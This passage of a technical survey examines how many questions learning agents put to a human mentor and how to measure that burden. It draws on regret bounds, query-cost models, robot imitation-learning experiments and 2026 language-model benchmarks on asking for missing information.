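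The first term doesn't contain $K$, so part of the failure probability remains however many delegations the mentor is willing to accept. This part comes from the chance that the agent discards the true hypothesis. If that happens, the proof no longer limits the number of delegations or rules out traps, though the agent may still do well.

The discount factor $\gamma$ weights a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, so the agent effectively looks ahead about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. This factor doesn't appear in the bound on delegations, so with a fixed $\eta$ the same cap applies however far ahead the agent looks. But the theorem's bound on regret contains the term $\eta N$, so $\eta$ has to shrink for the agent to approach the best possible performance. Kosoy lets $\eta$ fall like $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The limit on delegations then grows like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$, and the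 leftover probability shrinks like $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$. If the agent looks 10,000 times further ahead, the limit on delegations is about ten times higher and the leftover probability is about a tenth as large.

For any one discount factor, the theorem caps the total over an infinite run with high probability, but no single cap covers all discount factors. As with a fixed horizon, designers must choose $\gamma$ before the run starts. The chance of exceeding the cap can also be large at realistic values. In the same example, the version of the theorem that covers each hypothesis separately, rather than on average, brings this chance below 1% only when the agent looks ahead about $10^{17}$ steps, even if non-fatal mistakes do little harm.

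Plaut and colleagues point out that Kosoy's result also assumes a finite number of states, so an agent that runs long enough could ask about every one.

### Caps on each episode

When a task restarts regularly, designers can limit the questions in each episode instead. With at most $k$ questions in each of $M$ episodes, the mentor may get up to $kM$ questions in total. If every episode has $H$ steps, the agent may ask at a constant rate of $k/H$ forever. The hospital robot passes five junctions per delivery round, so a cap of one question per round still allows it to ask at a fifth of all junctions. After 10,000 rounds, the porter may have answered 10,000 questions.

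A small per-episode cap keeps bursts short, unlike a cap on the total or a vanishing rate. Any five consecutive junctions fall within at most two rounds, so they can produce at most two questions. If the hospital has 12 such robots, each completing six rounds an hour, the porter gets at most 72 questions an hour. At 20 seconds per answer, that is 24 minutes of work. But the cap doesn't stop all 12 robots from asking at once.

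A per-episode cap is a whole number, so it can't fall below one question without reaching zero. To make the query rate vanish, designers could allow a question only in some episodes, such as the 1st, 4th, 9th, 16th and so on, which permits about $\sqrt{M}$ questions in $M$ episodes. This would not suit BoMAI, because any cap shorter than the whole episode would mean never asking.

### Totals for training

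Other proofs count the questions needed to train an agent to a chosen standard, after which it runs without a mentor. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) presents STAGGER, an algorithm that asks exactly one question per training episode. The agent plays an episode with its current policy, picks one of the visited states at random, asks what the mentor would have done there, and updates its policy. It stops learning after $N$ episodes. For each later episode, it draws one of its $N$ training policies at random and follows it.

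The theorem assumes that the mentor is deterministic and that the mentor's policy is among $B$ candidates. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the final agent's expected reward per episode falls short of the mentor's by at most

$$\mu H\,\frac{\ln B+2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $\mu$ is the largest loss one wrong action can cause if the mentor takes over afterwards. With 100 steps, 1,024 candidates, 95% confidence and $\mu = 1$, the bound is about $1{,}292/N$. Lowering the bound on the shortfall to 1 unit per episode takes about 1,300 questions, and lowering it to 0.1 takes about 13,000.

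The query rate is a constant 1% during training and falls afterwards only because the questions stop. Over a million episodes after training, the 13,000 questions amount to about 0.013% of all steps. But the bound allows a shortfall of 0.1 in each of those episodes, or 100,000 units in total, and this limit grows with every further episode. If the agent instead kept training, it would ask a question in every episode, but the same theorem would limit its combined shortfall over any chosen number of episodes to about 1,292 units, because the final agent's shortfall is the average of those of its training policies. The designer can therefore bound either the total number of questions or the total regret.

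Li and Zhang also show that the unit of counting can change which method appears to burden the mentor less. Earlier work had found that asking during training generally cannot beat learning from recorded demonstrations when burden is measured by the number of whole episodes the mentor labels. When it is measured by the number of individual states labeled, STAGGER has the better guarantee as long as mistakes are easy to recover from and a single answer doesn't take much more effort than one step of a recording.

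The number of training questions also depends on what the agent has to represent. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, drop the assumption that the agent can represent the mentor's policy. Their algorithm, OVI, needs only a list of functions that includes the mentor's *value function*, which gives the expected reward from taking each action and then following the mentor. The value function can be much simpler than the policy. For example, if two corridors are equally good and the porter chooses between them on a whim, the value function doesn't need to describe how the porter chooses. OVI learns what to do at each step of an episode in order, collecting a new batch of answers for each step.

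The number of questions OVI needs to reach a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ grows like $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving the shortfall takes 16 times as many. For an improved version, OVI+, the number grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the shortfall takes four times as many, while STAGGER needs only twice as many. For episodes of ten steps, a maximum reward of 1, a list of 1,024 value functions, 95% confidence and a shortfall of 0.1, the bound for OVI+ is about a million questions, leaving out constants and some logarithms. The number needed in practice may be far smaller, since an approximation of OVI performed well in four simulated control tasks after only ten rounds of answers.

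These training totals are not comparable with Kosoy's cap on delegations, because STAGGER and OVI let a partly trained agent act and make mistakes. They therefore suit simulators and other settings that can be restarted safely. But they can be much easier on the mentor's schedule. STAGGER queries the mentor about a state from an episode that has already ended, so the mentor doesn't have to be available while the agent acts.

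### When the questions run out

Elimination stops after at most $N-1$ questions because there is nothing left to learn. If designers instead set a limit on the number of questions, the agent may reach it while still uncertain. For example, an agent with 1,024 candidates that asks at every disagreement could reach a limit of 100 questions with 924 candidates left.

It could then switch to following the majority, and it would make at most nine more mistakes if something reveals them to it. But if it had planned for the budget from the start, using the method in Sayedi and colleagues, it would have needed at most 64 questions and made at most one mistake.

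Guessing is not acceptable if a mistake could be permanent. An agent that meets a new and dangerous choice after it has used all its queries is no better off than one that never had a mentor, as in Kosoy's example of the trap.

A safer fallback is to use only actions the mentor might take under every remaining hypothesis. Kosoy's agent does this when it discards the hypothesis it was following, and it delegates only if no such action exists. A robot with no questions left could take a longer route that the porter is known to use, or wait at the junction if there is no such route. A car on a motorway or a surgical robot mid-operation may not have a safe way to wait.

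Running out of questions is less serious under a per-episode cap than under a lifetime budget, because the robot can return to the depot and ask again in the next episode. Designers could keep part of a lifetime budget in reserve for decisions that can't be undone, but the porter would then have to stay within reach for the whole run to answer.

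## Models that put a price on each question

Keeping a question in reserve makes sense only if the mistake it might prevent would be worse than the burden of answering it. Theorists can calculate how much regret an extra question removes, but it is harder to decide how large its burden on the mentor is in the same units.

### How much regret a question removes

Most of the results concern *prediction with expert advice*. At each step the agent chooses an action and suffers a loss between 0 and 1. It can draw on $N$ candidate rules (the "experts", which need not be people), and its regret is its total loss minus that of the best single rule in hindsight. In the *label-efficient* version, the agent learns the correct outcome only if it asks, and only after it has acted, so the answer helps only with later steps.

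Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook *Prediction Learning and Games* (2006) analyses an agent that tosses a biased coin at each step to decide whether to ask. After each answer, it lowers the weight of the candidates that did badly. If it asks $k$ questions on average, its expected regret is at most

$$T\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{k}}.$$

With two candidates and a million steps, this is about 11,800 for 10,000 questions and 5,900 for 40,000. Halving the regret takes four times as many questions.

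No other method of choosing when to ask does much better in the worst case. With two candidates, every method has some sequence of outcomes for which the expected regret is at least $0.14\,T/\sqrt{k}$. For $k = 10{,}000$, the proof uses a coin that lands heads either 50.25% or 49.75% of the time. Even after 10,000 answers, the agent has at least a 28% chance of betting on the wrong side, and each wrong bet adds 0.005 to the expected regret. Expected regret therefore grows by at least 0.0014 per step, or 1,400 over a million steps. This rate depends on the number of answers and not on the length of the run, so under any fixed cap the total regret can grow in proportion to $T$.

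The same number of questions can guarantee fewer mistakes if one candidate is always right. Plaut and colleagues show how to convert any learner that sees every answer into one that asks about $k$ randomly chosen steps. If the original learner's regret over $k$ steps is at most $R(k)$, the new one's regret over $T$ steps is at most $(T/k)\,R(k)$, because its average regret on a random sample of steps carries over to the whole run. A typical $R(k)$ is about $\sqrt{k}$, which gives $T/\sqrt{k}$ again. But when one of 1,024 candidates is always right, the halving algorithm makes at most ten mistakes, however many answers it sees, so with 10,000 questions in a million steps, the converted learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes on average. An agent that imitates a deterministic mentor can reach this faster rate if its candidates include the mentor's policy.

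*Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (Russo, Celli and colleagues, 2024) studies a more helpful kind of answer, which identifies the best action before the agent acts. Its example is a platform that sends some posts to human reviewers and moderates the rest automatically. If the platform also sees the loss of every action after each step without asking, its regret over $T$ steps is of order $\sqrt{T}$ with no questions and $T/k$ with $k$ questions, once $k$ exceeds $\sqrt{T}$. Over a million steps, asking questions on 1% of steps (10,000 questions) cuts the regret from about 1,000 to about 100.

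The effect is so large because the questions let the agent learn faster. An agent that quickly shifts weight towards the candidates that are doing well normally overreacts to recent losses. But on the steps where it asks, the agent takes the best action for that step, which can beat the best fixed action. If it asks at random, these gains can offset the harm from overreacting.

The table compares these rates for a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The last column covers a platform that observes losses only when it makes a query.

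| Questions | Answer after acting, one candidate always right | Answer after acting, no perfect candidate | Best action revealed, free feedback | Best action revealed, feedback only when asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 3,200 | 10 | 100 |

### Where $\log T$ and $\sqrt{T}$ come from

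Average regret can tend to zero if the number of queries grows without limit, even very slowly, but not if it has a fixed cap. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction*, prove that growth only slightly faster than $\log T$ is enough. Their agent uses the doubling trick, which gives about $\log_2 T$ phases. In each phase it needs to ask only a few more questions than in the one before to ensure that its regret bound fails in only finitely many phases.

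Suppose the agent asks $(\log_2 T)^2$ questions, which is about 400 over a million steps and 900 over a billion. The lower bound above implies a worst-case regret of at least 7,000 over a million steps and 4.7 million over a billion. The average regret per step can therefore fall while the total rises more than 600-fold.

Agents can also ask selectively instead of at random. In *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023) make the probability of asking depend on how much the candidates disagree. If one of 1,024 candidates is perfect, the agent asks with probability only 1/10 when a single candidate disagrees with the rest, and its expected number of mistakes still stays within the halving algorithm's limit of ten.

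When no candidate is perfect, the agent asks a question with probability at most about $4x(1-x)$ plus a small constant, where $x$ is the share of the weight behind one of two predictions. The first term is 36% for a 90–10 split and about 4% for a 99–1 split. If one candidate beats all the others by at least $\Delta$ per step on average, the agent asks roughly $\sqrt{T}/\Delta^2$ questions over $T$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The $\sqrt{T}$ comes from the small constant. With two candidates and a million steps, the constant alone leads to about 785 questions, even if the candidates never disagree. These questions protect the agent in case its leading candidate stops being the best. If no candidate is clearly best, keeping regret to order $\sqrt{T}$ can require questions on a fixed fraction of all steps.

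The query bound of Sekhari and colleagues contains a logarithm of the run's length $T$ when the agent has to estimate a model of the mentor with continuously adjustable numbers. This is because the bound includes the regret of the regression method that fits the model. That regret is constant for a finite list of models but grows like $d\ln T$ for linear models with $d$ adjustable numbers. If the mentor always has a clear preference, a billion-step run then needs about 50% more questions than a million-step run, ignoring further logarithmic factors.

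### The best number of questions

Suppose each question costs $c$ in the same units as regret, and leave out constants and logarithms. If $k$ questions reduce regret to $T/k$, the total cost is $ck + T/k$. One more question adds $c$ and removes about $T/k^2$, so the agent should keep asking until these are equal:

$$k=\sqrt{T/c}.$$

If the regret is $T/\sqrt{k}$ instead, one more question removes about $T/(2k^{3/2})$, and the best count is

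$$k=\left(\frac{T}{2c}\right)^{2/3}.$$

For a million steps, these formulas give the following figures.

| Regret | Price per question | Best number of questions | Cost of the questions | Remaining regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T/k$ | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $T/k$ | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| $T/\sqrt{k}$ | 1 | 6,300 | 6,300 | 12,600 |
| $T/\sqrt{k}$ | 100 | 292 | 29,200 | 58,500 |

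If the price of a question rises 100-fold, the agent should ask a tenth as many questions under $T/k$ and about a twentieth as many under $T/\sqrt{k}$. Its total spending on questions still rises.

The $T/k$ rows don't apply to the platform that gets free feedback. If that platform never asks, its regret is about $\sqrt{T}$, or 1,000, which is less than the total of 2,000 in the first row. By these rough orders of magnitude, asking lowers the platform's total only if a question costs less than a quarter of a unit.

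Both formulas grow with $T$, so any fixed cap eventually allows too few questions. Suppose each question has a price of 1 and regret is $T/k$ after $k$ questions. A cap of 1,000 is then ideal for a million steps, but over a billion steps the capped agent incurs about a million in regret. The best count for that longer run is about 31,600 questions, with a total cost of about 63,000, so the cap makes the total cost about 16 times as high.

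The argument against caps applies when some uncertainty always remains, as with the nearly fair coin. It does not apply to elimination, for which $N-1$ questions are always enough.

### Paying to see rewards

Other models put the price on feedback about rewards. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that sees the reward for its last action only if it pays $c$. In the simplest case, called a *bandit*, the agent repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of actions with unknown average rewards. The person who supplies the rewards grades an action the agent has already taken. The grade tells the agent less than a mentor would by showing it what to do, and it comes too late to prevent a mistake in that action.

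In the worst case, regret plus payments grows like $T^{2/3}$, compared with $T^{1/2}$ when the agent sees rewards for free. The faster growth comes from actions that are nearly equally good, which take many observations to tell apart. A free observation adds at most the small difference between the actions to regret, but a paid one costs $c$ however small that difference is.

Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, prove that the worst-case cost is at least of order $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. They match this rate by minimising the same kind of expression as above. Their agent starts by querying the reward $(TK/2c)^{2/3}$ times and then never queries it again, where $K$ is a constant that depends on the learning algorithm.

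A price per question also determines which differences between actions are too small to be worth investigating. To tell two actions apart when their average rewards differ by $\Delta$, the agent may need about $8\ln(2T/\delta)/\Delta^2$ observations, each requiring a question, where $T$ is the number of steps and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of error. Choosing the worse action at every step loses $T\Delta$ in reward. With a million steps, a price of 1 and a 5% chance of error, the total price of the questions equals this loss when $\Delta$ is about 0.05. At a price of 100, the agent shouldn't ask questions to resolve differences below about 0.24. A high price therefore justifies leaving fairly large mistakes uncorrected, which may be acceptable for film recommendations but not for surgery.

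An agent that decides when to pay also has to plan several observations ahead, because a single observation rarely changes which option it prefers. Krueger and colleagues propose a rule that estimates how many observations would be needed to overturn the current favourite. If the agent has observed the runner-up nine times and it trails by 0.2, the estimate is eight. At a price of 2, eight observations would cost 16, so in the rule's simplest form the agent pays only if it expects to lose more than 16 by committing now. In simulations of 10,000 steps with prices of 2 and 50, this rule was never quite the best, but it handled different prices better than the other rules. One of those asked with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ regardless of the price, and sometimes did poorly as a result.

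### Asking everything at the start

Krueger and colleagues argue that the agent in a bandit should query for a while and then stop for good. If it skips a query, it gains no information and has less time left to use an answer, so querying can only become less worthwhile.

*The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) proves a general version. Any method for deciding when to ask can be rearranged so that all its paid steps come first, in their original order. The agent then picks at random one of the actions that the original method would have taken on its unpaid steps, and repeats it for the rest of the run. The expected cost stays the same because the agent learns nothing on unpaid steps and the average rewards never change.

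This schedule is much better for the person answering the questions than a slowly falling query rate. With 6,300 questions in a million steps, they would be busy for the first 0.6% of the run and could then leave. The number of questions still grows with the planned horizon, so no single cap covers all horizons, but the person knows in advance when their work in any one run will end.

The count can also grow much more slowly if the best action is clearly better than the rest. In the analysis by Schur and colleagues, each inferior action then adds roughly $(\Delta+c)/\Delta^2$ to the problem's difficulty, where $\Delta$ is now its shortfall from the best action, and the total is multiplied by $\log T$. At a price of 1, an action that is worse by 0.1 adds 110, and one worse by 0.05 adds 420. *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (Mitra and Gopalan, 2019) finds a similar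 saving if the losses of the best action vary little over time. If the sum of their squared deviations from the average is 1,000 over a million steps, the cost is about 1,000 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Front-loading is less useful when the agent meets different kinds of situation, because it can't pay for feedback on a situation that hasn't occurred yet. A hospital robot, for example, might not reach a rarely used wing until its second year, and would need someone available to answer its questions then. Tucker and colleagues therefore propose a separate rule for such tasks, under which the agent can start paying again when an unfamiliar case arises. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) extends the lower bound to $d$ unrelated kinds of situation and $K$ actions, giving $(cKd)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ up to logarithms. Going from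 one kind of situation to eight therefore doubles the bound.

### Choosing the price

All these calculations need a value for $c$, which Plaut and colleagues avoid setting because "it is unclear how to choose the tradeoff parameter."

A rough guess may still be good enough. If the regret is $T/k$ and the designer's estimate of $c$ is wrong by a factor of four in either direction, the total cost is only 25% above the minimum. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of 100, the cost is about five times the minimum. A hospital could probably price a porter's time within a factor of four, at least when a wrong turn merely delays a parcel. It would find it much harder to decide how many interruptions are worth a 1-in-100,000 reduction in the risk of a patient's death, which is closer to the choice Plaut and colleagues have in mind.

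Setting a single price per question also assumes that every question is equally burdensome. In practice, a question that arrives while the porter is already answering another is less of a burden than one that interrupts other work, and some of the burden exists even if no question comes.

### A bill with three charges

A simple formula separates these costs:

$$\text{cost}_T = s\,A_T + b\,I_T + a\,N_T.$$

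Here $A_T$ is the number of steps the mentor is on call, $I_T$ is the number of separate interruptions and $N_T$ is the number of queries. The charges are $s$ for each step on call, $b$ for each interruption and $a$ for each answer.

Suppose being on call takes 3 seconds from the porter's other work at each junction, each interruption takes a minute and each answer takes 20 seconds. In the opening example, the robot passed 20 junctions and asked six questions in four interruptions. The porter therefore loses 60 seconds to being on call, 240 to interruptions and 120 to answers, or seven minutes in total.

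A robot whose query count follows $\sqrt{T}$ asks 1,000 questions in a million junctions. If each question is a separate interruption, the answers take 5.6 hours, the interruptions take up 16.7 hours, and standby takes up 833 hours. Cutting the number of questions to 100 would reduce the total time by only about 2%.

| Guarantee or schedule | Answers | Interruptions | Standby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing query rate | Sublinear, possibly without limit | No more than the number of answers | $sT$ |
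| Bounded total of $K$ | At most $aK$ | At most $bK$ | $sT$, unless the agent uses all $K$ questions and the mentor leaves |
| Cap of $k$ per episode of $H$ steps | Up to $akT/H$ | Up to $bkT/H$ | $sT$ |
| All $k$ questions in the first $k$ steps | $ak$ | $b$ | $sk$ |

If the mentor must stay on standby, the total cost grows in proportion to $T$ under every guarantee. With a vanishing query rate, the average cost per step falls towards $s$ rather than zero. Such an agent becomes self-sufficient by Plaut and colleagues' definition, even though a mentor must remain available to answer its questions.

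Standby also means that each question takes more of the mentor's time when questions are rare. If the agent asks on a fraction $q$ of steps, and each question is a separate interruption, the mentor spends $a + b + s/q$ per question. With the porter's figures, this is 110 seconds if the robot asks at one junction in ten and about 51 minutes if it asks at one in a thousand. As the query rate tends to zero, the time per question grows without limit.

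Krueger and colleagues recognise that keeping a person on call is a burden in itself, and suggest a query price that depends on the situation. This would help account for interruptions, since the price could be higher when the person is busy. It wouldn't account for time on standby, because a mentor who waits all day without receiving a question adds nothing to the total price.

The guarantees limit interruptions only by limiting questions, so an agent that asks more questions can take up less of the mentor's time. A thousand questions asked separately take up about 22 hours of the porter's time in interruptions and answers, while two thousand questions asked in 200 batches of ten take up about 14 hours.

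To reduce standby time, the designers have to let the mentor leave. If the robot could ask all 1,000 questions at its first 1,000 junctions, the mentor's total time would be about 6.4 hours instead of 856. If it can't, it might still save up its questions for a scheduled visit. Krueger and colleagues point out that an agent whose description of a situation includes everything relevant could ask about past or hypothetical situations. The mentor then doesn't need to be present when the situation arises, as long as the agent can do something safe in the meantime.

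### What discounting changes

Krueger and colleagues also consider agents that discount future rewards and query costs. With a discount factor $\gamma$, a constant cost of $s$ per step adds up to about $s/(1-\gamma)$ instead of growing without bound.

Discounting removes most of the difference between asking forever and stopping. With $\gamma = 0.999999$, the effective horizon is a million steps. An agent that asks with probability $1/t$ never stops asking, but its expected discounted number of questions is about 13.8. An agent that asks with probability $1/t^2$ eventually stops, and its expected discounted number is about 1.6. Discounting also makes a fixed cap easier to defend, because the mistakes made after the cap is reached add up to a finite discounted loss. Replacing $T$ with the effective horizon in the earlier formula gives roughly $\sqrt{1/(c(1-\gamma))}$ questions, or 1,000 at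 a price of $c = 1$, even if the run never ends.

Standby still takes up the most time for a planner who looks far ahead. With the same discount factor and the porter's charges, permanent standby comes to about 833 hours, while questions whose number grows as $\sqrt{T}$ come to about 20. Discounting gives the agent a reason to postpone questions, but the saving is small compared with the time the mentor spends waiting for them. Spreading 1,000 questions evenly over the first million steps reduces their discounted number to 632, but the discounted total is still about 541 hours, compared with 6.4 hours if the agent asks them all at the start.

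The appropriate discount factor depends on whose burden the designer is measuring. If a hospital discounts its budget by 5% a year and its robot takes one step per second, the effective horizon is about 650 million steps. At a price of 1 per question, the formula then recommends about 25,000 questions. The hospital would count a question in the twentieth year as 38% of a question today, although answering it would be just as much work for the porter on duty.

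## Simulation experiments: what gets counted and what was found

Experiments can show how many questions an agent asks in practice, which may be far fewer than a worst-case theorem allows. But experimenters have counted questions in several units, few of which match the quantities the theorems bound.

### Asking on a chosen share of steps

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin. In the training levels the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, but the agent ignored it and kept running right. The mentor was a second program that had trained on the test levels. Whenever the agent asked for help, the mentor chose the agent's action for one step. A run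 earned 10 if the agent reached the coin and 0 otherwise.

Five of the triggers for asking used the agent's uncertainty about what to do, such as a low probability for its most likely action. Trinh and colleagues set each threshold at a percentile of the values recorded in training. For example, a threshold at the 20th percentile made the agent ask on about 20% of test steps. The team compared triggers that made the agent ask on the same share of steps, using 1,000 levels for each setting. They didn't set a penalty for each question, because they thought it would vary too much between applications.

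Asking improved the results under all five triggers, even when the agent asked very rarely. But the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin. An agent that asked at random did significantly better, and about as well as one that asked when an anomaly detector flagged the game image as unusual. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random asking works because some of the help comes early enough to matter. A trigger trained on the test levels themselves, which designers wouldn't normally have, did far better than any of these. With it, the agent asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The share of steps spent asking is therefore a poor guide to how much the questions help.

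The agent didn't learn from the answers, so nothing in the design would make its query rate fall with experience. The experiment tests when an agent should ask, but not whether it would need to ask less over time.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. Each query subtracts a fraction $\alpha$ of the expert's average reward per step from the agent's reward. If the expert earns 10 units of reward in 50 steps, a query subtracts 0.1 at $\alpha = 0.5$. At $\alpha = 1$, an agent that always defers earns about zero. The final score combines the results for several values of $\alpha$, so nobody has to choose one.

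This ties the penalty for a question to the value of the task, although the mentor's effort may have little to do with that value. A porter might take 20 seconds to answer a question about a parcel, whether it holds bandages or blood for a transfusion. None of the 23 methods that Danesh and colleagues compared came first in more than three environments, and random asking again beat more elaborate methods in several. The researchers acknowledge that the real burden of a query may change with the context, and that they tested only tasks that restart.

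### Counting interruptions as well as answers

Robot researchers had already begun to count interruptions separately. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, define the supervisor's burden in one episode as

$$B = L\,C + D.$$

$C$ is the expected number of switches between robot and human control, in either direction, $D$ is the expected number of human actions, and $L$ is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. These correspond to the interruption and answer terms in the earlier three-part formula, without the standby term. In an example from the paper, a supervisor who takes over ten times for two actions each has a burden of $20L + 20$, while one who takes over twice for ten actions each has a burden of $4L + 20$. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the burden falls from 120 to 40, with the same 20 human actions.

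LazyDAgger's predecessor, SafeDAgger, hands control to the human when it predicts that the robot's action would differ too much from the human's, and takes control back as soon as it no longer predicts this. LazyDAgger waits to take control back until the robot's proposed action closely matches what the human actually does. On three simulated walking and running tasks, LazyDAgger made 79%, 56% and 46% fewer switches than SafeDAgger. On the third task it also required many more human actions, so its burden was lower than SafeDAgger's only if a switch took longer than 7.6 actions.

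Hoque and colleagues then tested both methods with a human supervisor and a real robot that had to smooth, align and fold a cloth. Neither method updated the robot's policy during this test. The figures cover ten trials of each method.

| | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 2 | 8 |
| Switches | 53 | 21 |
| Human actions | 34 | 43 |
| Robot actions | 108 | 47 |
| Human share of all actions | 24% | 48% |
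| Burden if a switch takes 1 action | 87 | 64 |
| Burden if a switch takes 10 actions | 564 | 253 |

LazyDAgger needed more human actions, and its query rate was twice as high. Yet its burden was lower if a switch took more than 0.28 times as long as an action. The query rate is misleading here partly because successful trials tend to be shorter. The robot itself took fewer than half as many actions, which raised the human share.

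*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly the same formula, $B = C(L + I)$. Here $C$ counts only the human's takeovers, $I$ is the number of human actions per takeover, and $L$ covers the switches at both ends of a takeover. The robot asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar or when it estimates a low chance of finishing the task. In one simulation, the robot had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. The middle columns of the table are averages per successful training episode.

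| Algorithm | Takeovers | Human actions | Human share of actions | Success without help after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 18% | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 11% | 48% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 42% | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted the supervisor least but required the most human actions. On these averages, its burden is below SafeDAgger's if the two switches together take longer than about 8 actions, and below LazyDAgger's only if they take longer than about 52. It may therefore be better suited to a supervisor who has to walk to the robot than to one who already has it on a screen. The extra human actions may also have been worthwhile, since the trained robot succeeded much more often on its own.

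The supervisor gives ThriftyDAgger an "intervention budget", a target rate. With a budget of 0.01, the algorithm sets its thresholds for unfamiliarity and risk at the 99th percentile of the values for states the robot has already visited. The measured rates were 1.15% for takeovers due to unfamiliarity and 0.79% for those due to risk. Some states will rank in the top 1% however good the robot becomes, so if the algorithm kept resetting its thresholds this way, it would tend to ask at a roughly constant rate. The budget limits the supervisor's work per hour, but it doesn't guarantee that the query rate vanishes or that the total number of queries is bounded.

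### Many robots and a few supervisors

Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots while playing a memory game with pairs of cards. Each session lasted 350 steps. With SafeDAgger, participants made 22.1 takeovers and 234 actions on average and found 17.7 pairs. With LazyDAgger, they made 10.0 takeovers and 220 actions and found 20.9 pairs. With ThriftyDAgger, they made 7.9 takeovers and 179 actions and found 33.0 pairs.

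LazyDAgger halved SafeDAgger's number of interruptions, but this added only about three pairs. ThriftyDAgger also left participants more time for the game, about 171 free steps compared with 116 under SafeDAgger if each action took one step. At SafeDAgger's rate of pairs per free step, the extra time would account for a little over half of the improvement. The rest may come from fewer interruptions, though ten participants are too few to establish this. Participants also reported less frustration and mental load with LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger than with SafeDAgger, so interruptions may be a burden even when they barely lower the game score.

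Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, simulated 100 robots with ten supervisors for 10,000 steps. The supervisors were also programs, and each could help only one robot at a time. At most 10% of the robots could therefore get help at any step, however many needed it. The paper's main measure is the return on human effort,

$$\frac{M}{N}\cdot\frac{\text{total reward of the fleet}}{1+\text{total time spent helping}},$$

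where $M$ is the number of supervisors and $N$ is the number of robots. The best method first helped robots that had fallen or got stuck, then those that were uncertain, then those at risk of failing. At the start it left stuck robots idle, so that the supervisors could spend their time on demonstrations. Its return was up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives.

The return on human effort does not count the time supervisors spend waiting. Suppose ten supervisors are on duty for a total of 100,000 supervisor-steps while the fleet completes 1,000 tasks. If they spend 5,000 of those steps helping robots instead of 50,000, the return is about ten times higher, even though they are on duty for just as long. The simulation also assumes that supervisors can move between robots instantly, so it omits the switching burden that LazyDAgger was designed to reduce.

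In a physical test with four robot arms and two people, the same method did only slightly better than the alternatives. Hoque and colleagues suggest that this is partly because people choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, so the robot remains uncertain about what the person would do even where it doesn't need help. The same problem arises when a mentor is undecided at a junction.

### Language models that have to notice missing information

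Language-model agents often work for a user who knows something they don't, such as which of two similar database columns is the right one. Benchmarks from 2026 remove such information from a task and check whether the agent asks for it.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) adds "blockers" to 300 programming and database tasks, with an average of 3.8 per task. Blockers are missing, ambiguous or contradictory requirements, and the agent must resolve all of them to pass a task. It can ask a simulated human any number of questions, but gets useful answers only to those that concern a blocker. The benchmark measures *recall*, the share of blockers the agent resolves, and *precision*, the share of its questions that concern a blocker. The table gives the results for database tasks, with models that were current in spring 2026. The question counts are estimates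 that assume each relevant question resolves a different blocker.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Questions per task | Tasks passed with all information | Tasks passed when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 1.0 | 86% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 1.6 | 86% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 6.3 | 89% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 4.3 | 91% | 39% |

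The two GPT models put the least burden on the human, but they usually failed because they asked too little. Gemini resolved about the same share of blockers as Claude but asked roughly 50% more questions.

Most of the gaps became visible only during the work, so the agents couldn't have asked everything at the start, and a human mentor would have had to stay available throughout. When Claude had the task description but couldn't explore the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%.

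Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. Ignoring a further reward at the end of the task, asking raises the model's expected reward whenever the chance of relevance is above 25%. Each relevant question adds to the reward, although a person still has to answer it. The training improved both recall and precision.

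In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models on 74 computer tasks, such as booking a trip or sending an email. Another model played the users, who phrased the same task in different ways and often left out details. Each agent could ask at most five questions per task. In 3,330 runs, the agents asked 609 questions, or roughly one for every five runs, so the cap rarely mattered. On tasks that involved finding information, where users left out the most, GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. None of the other seven models asked in more than 5%.

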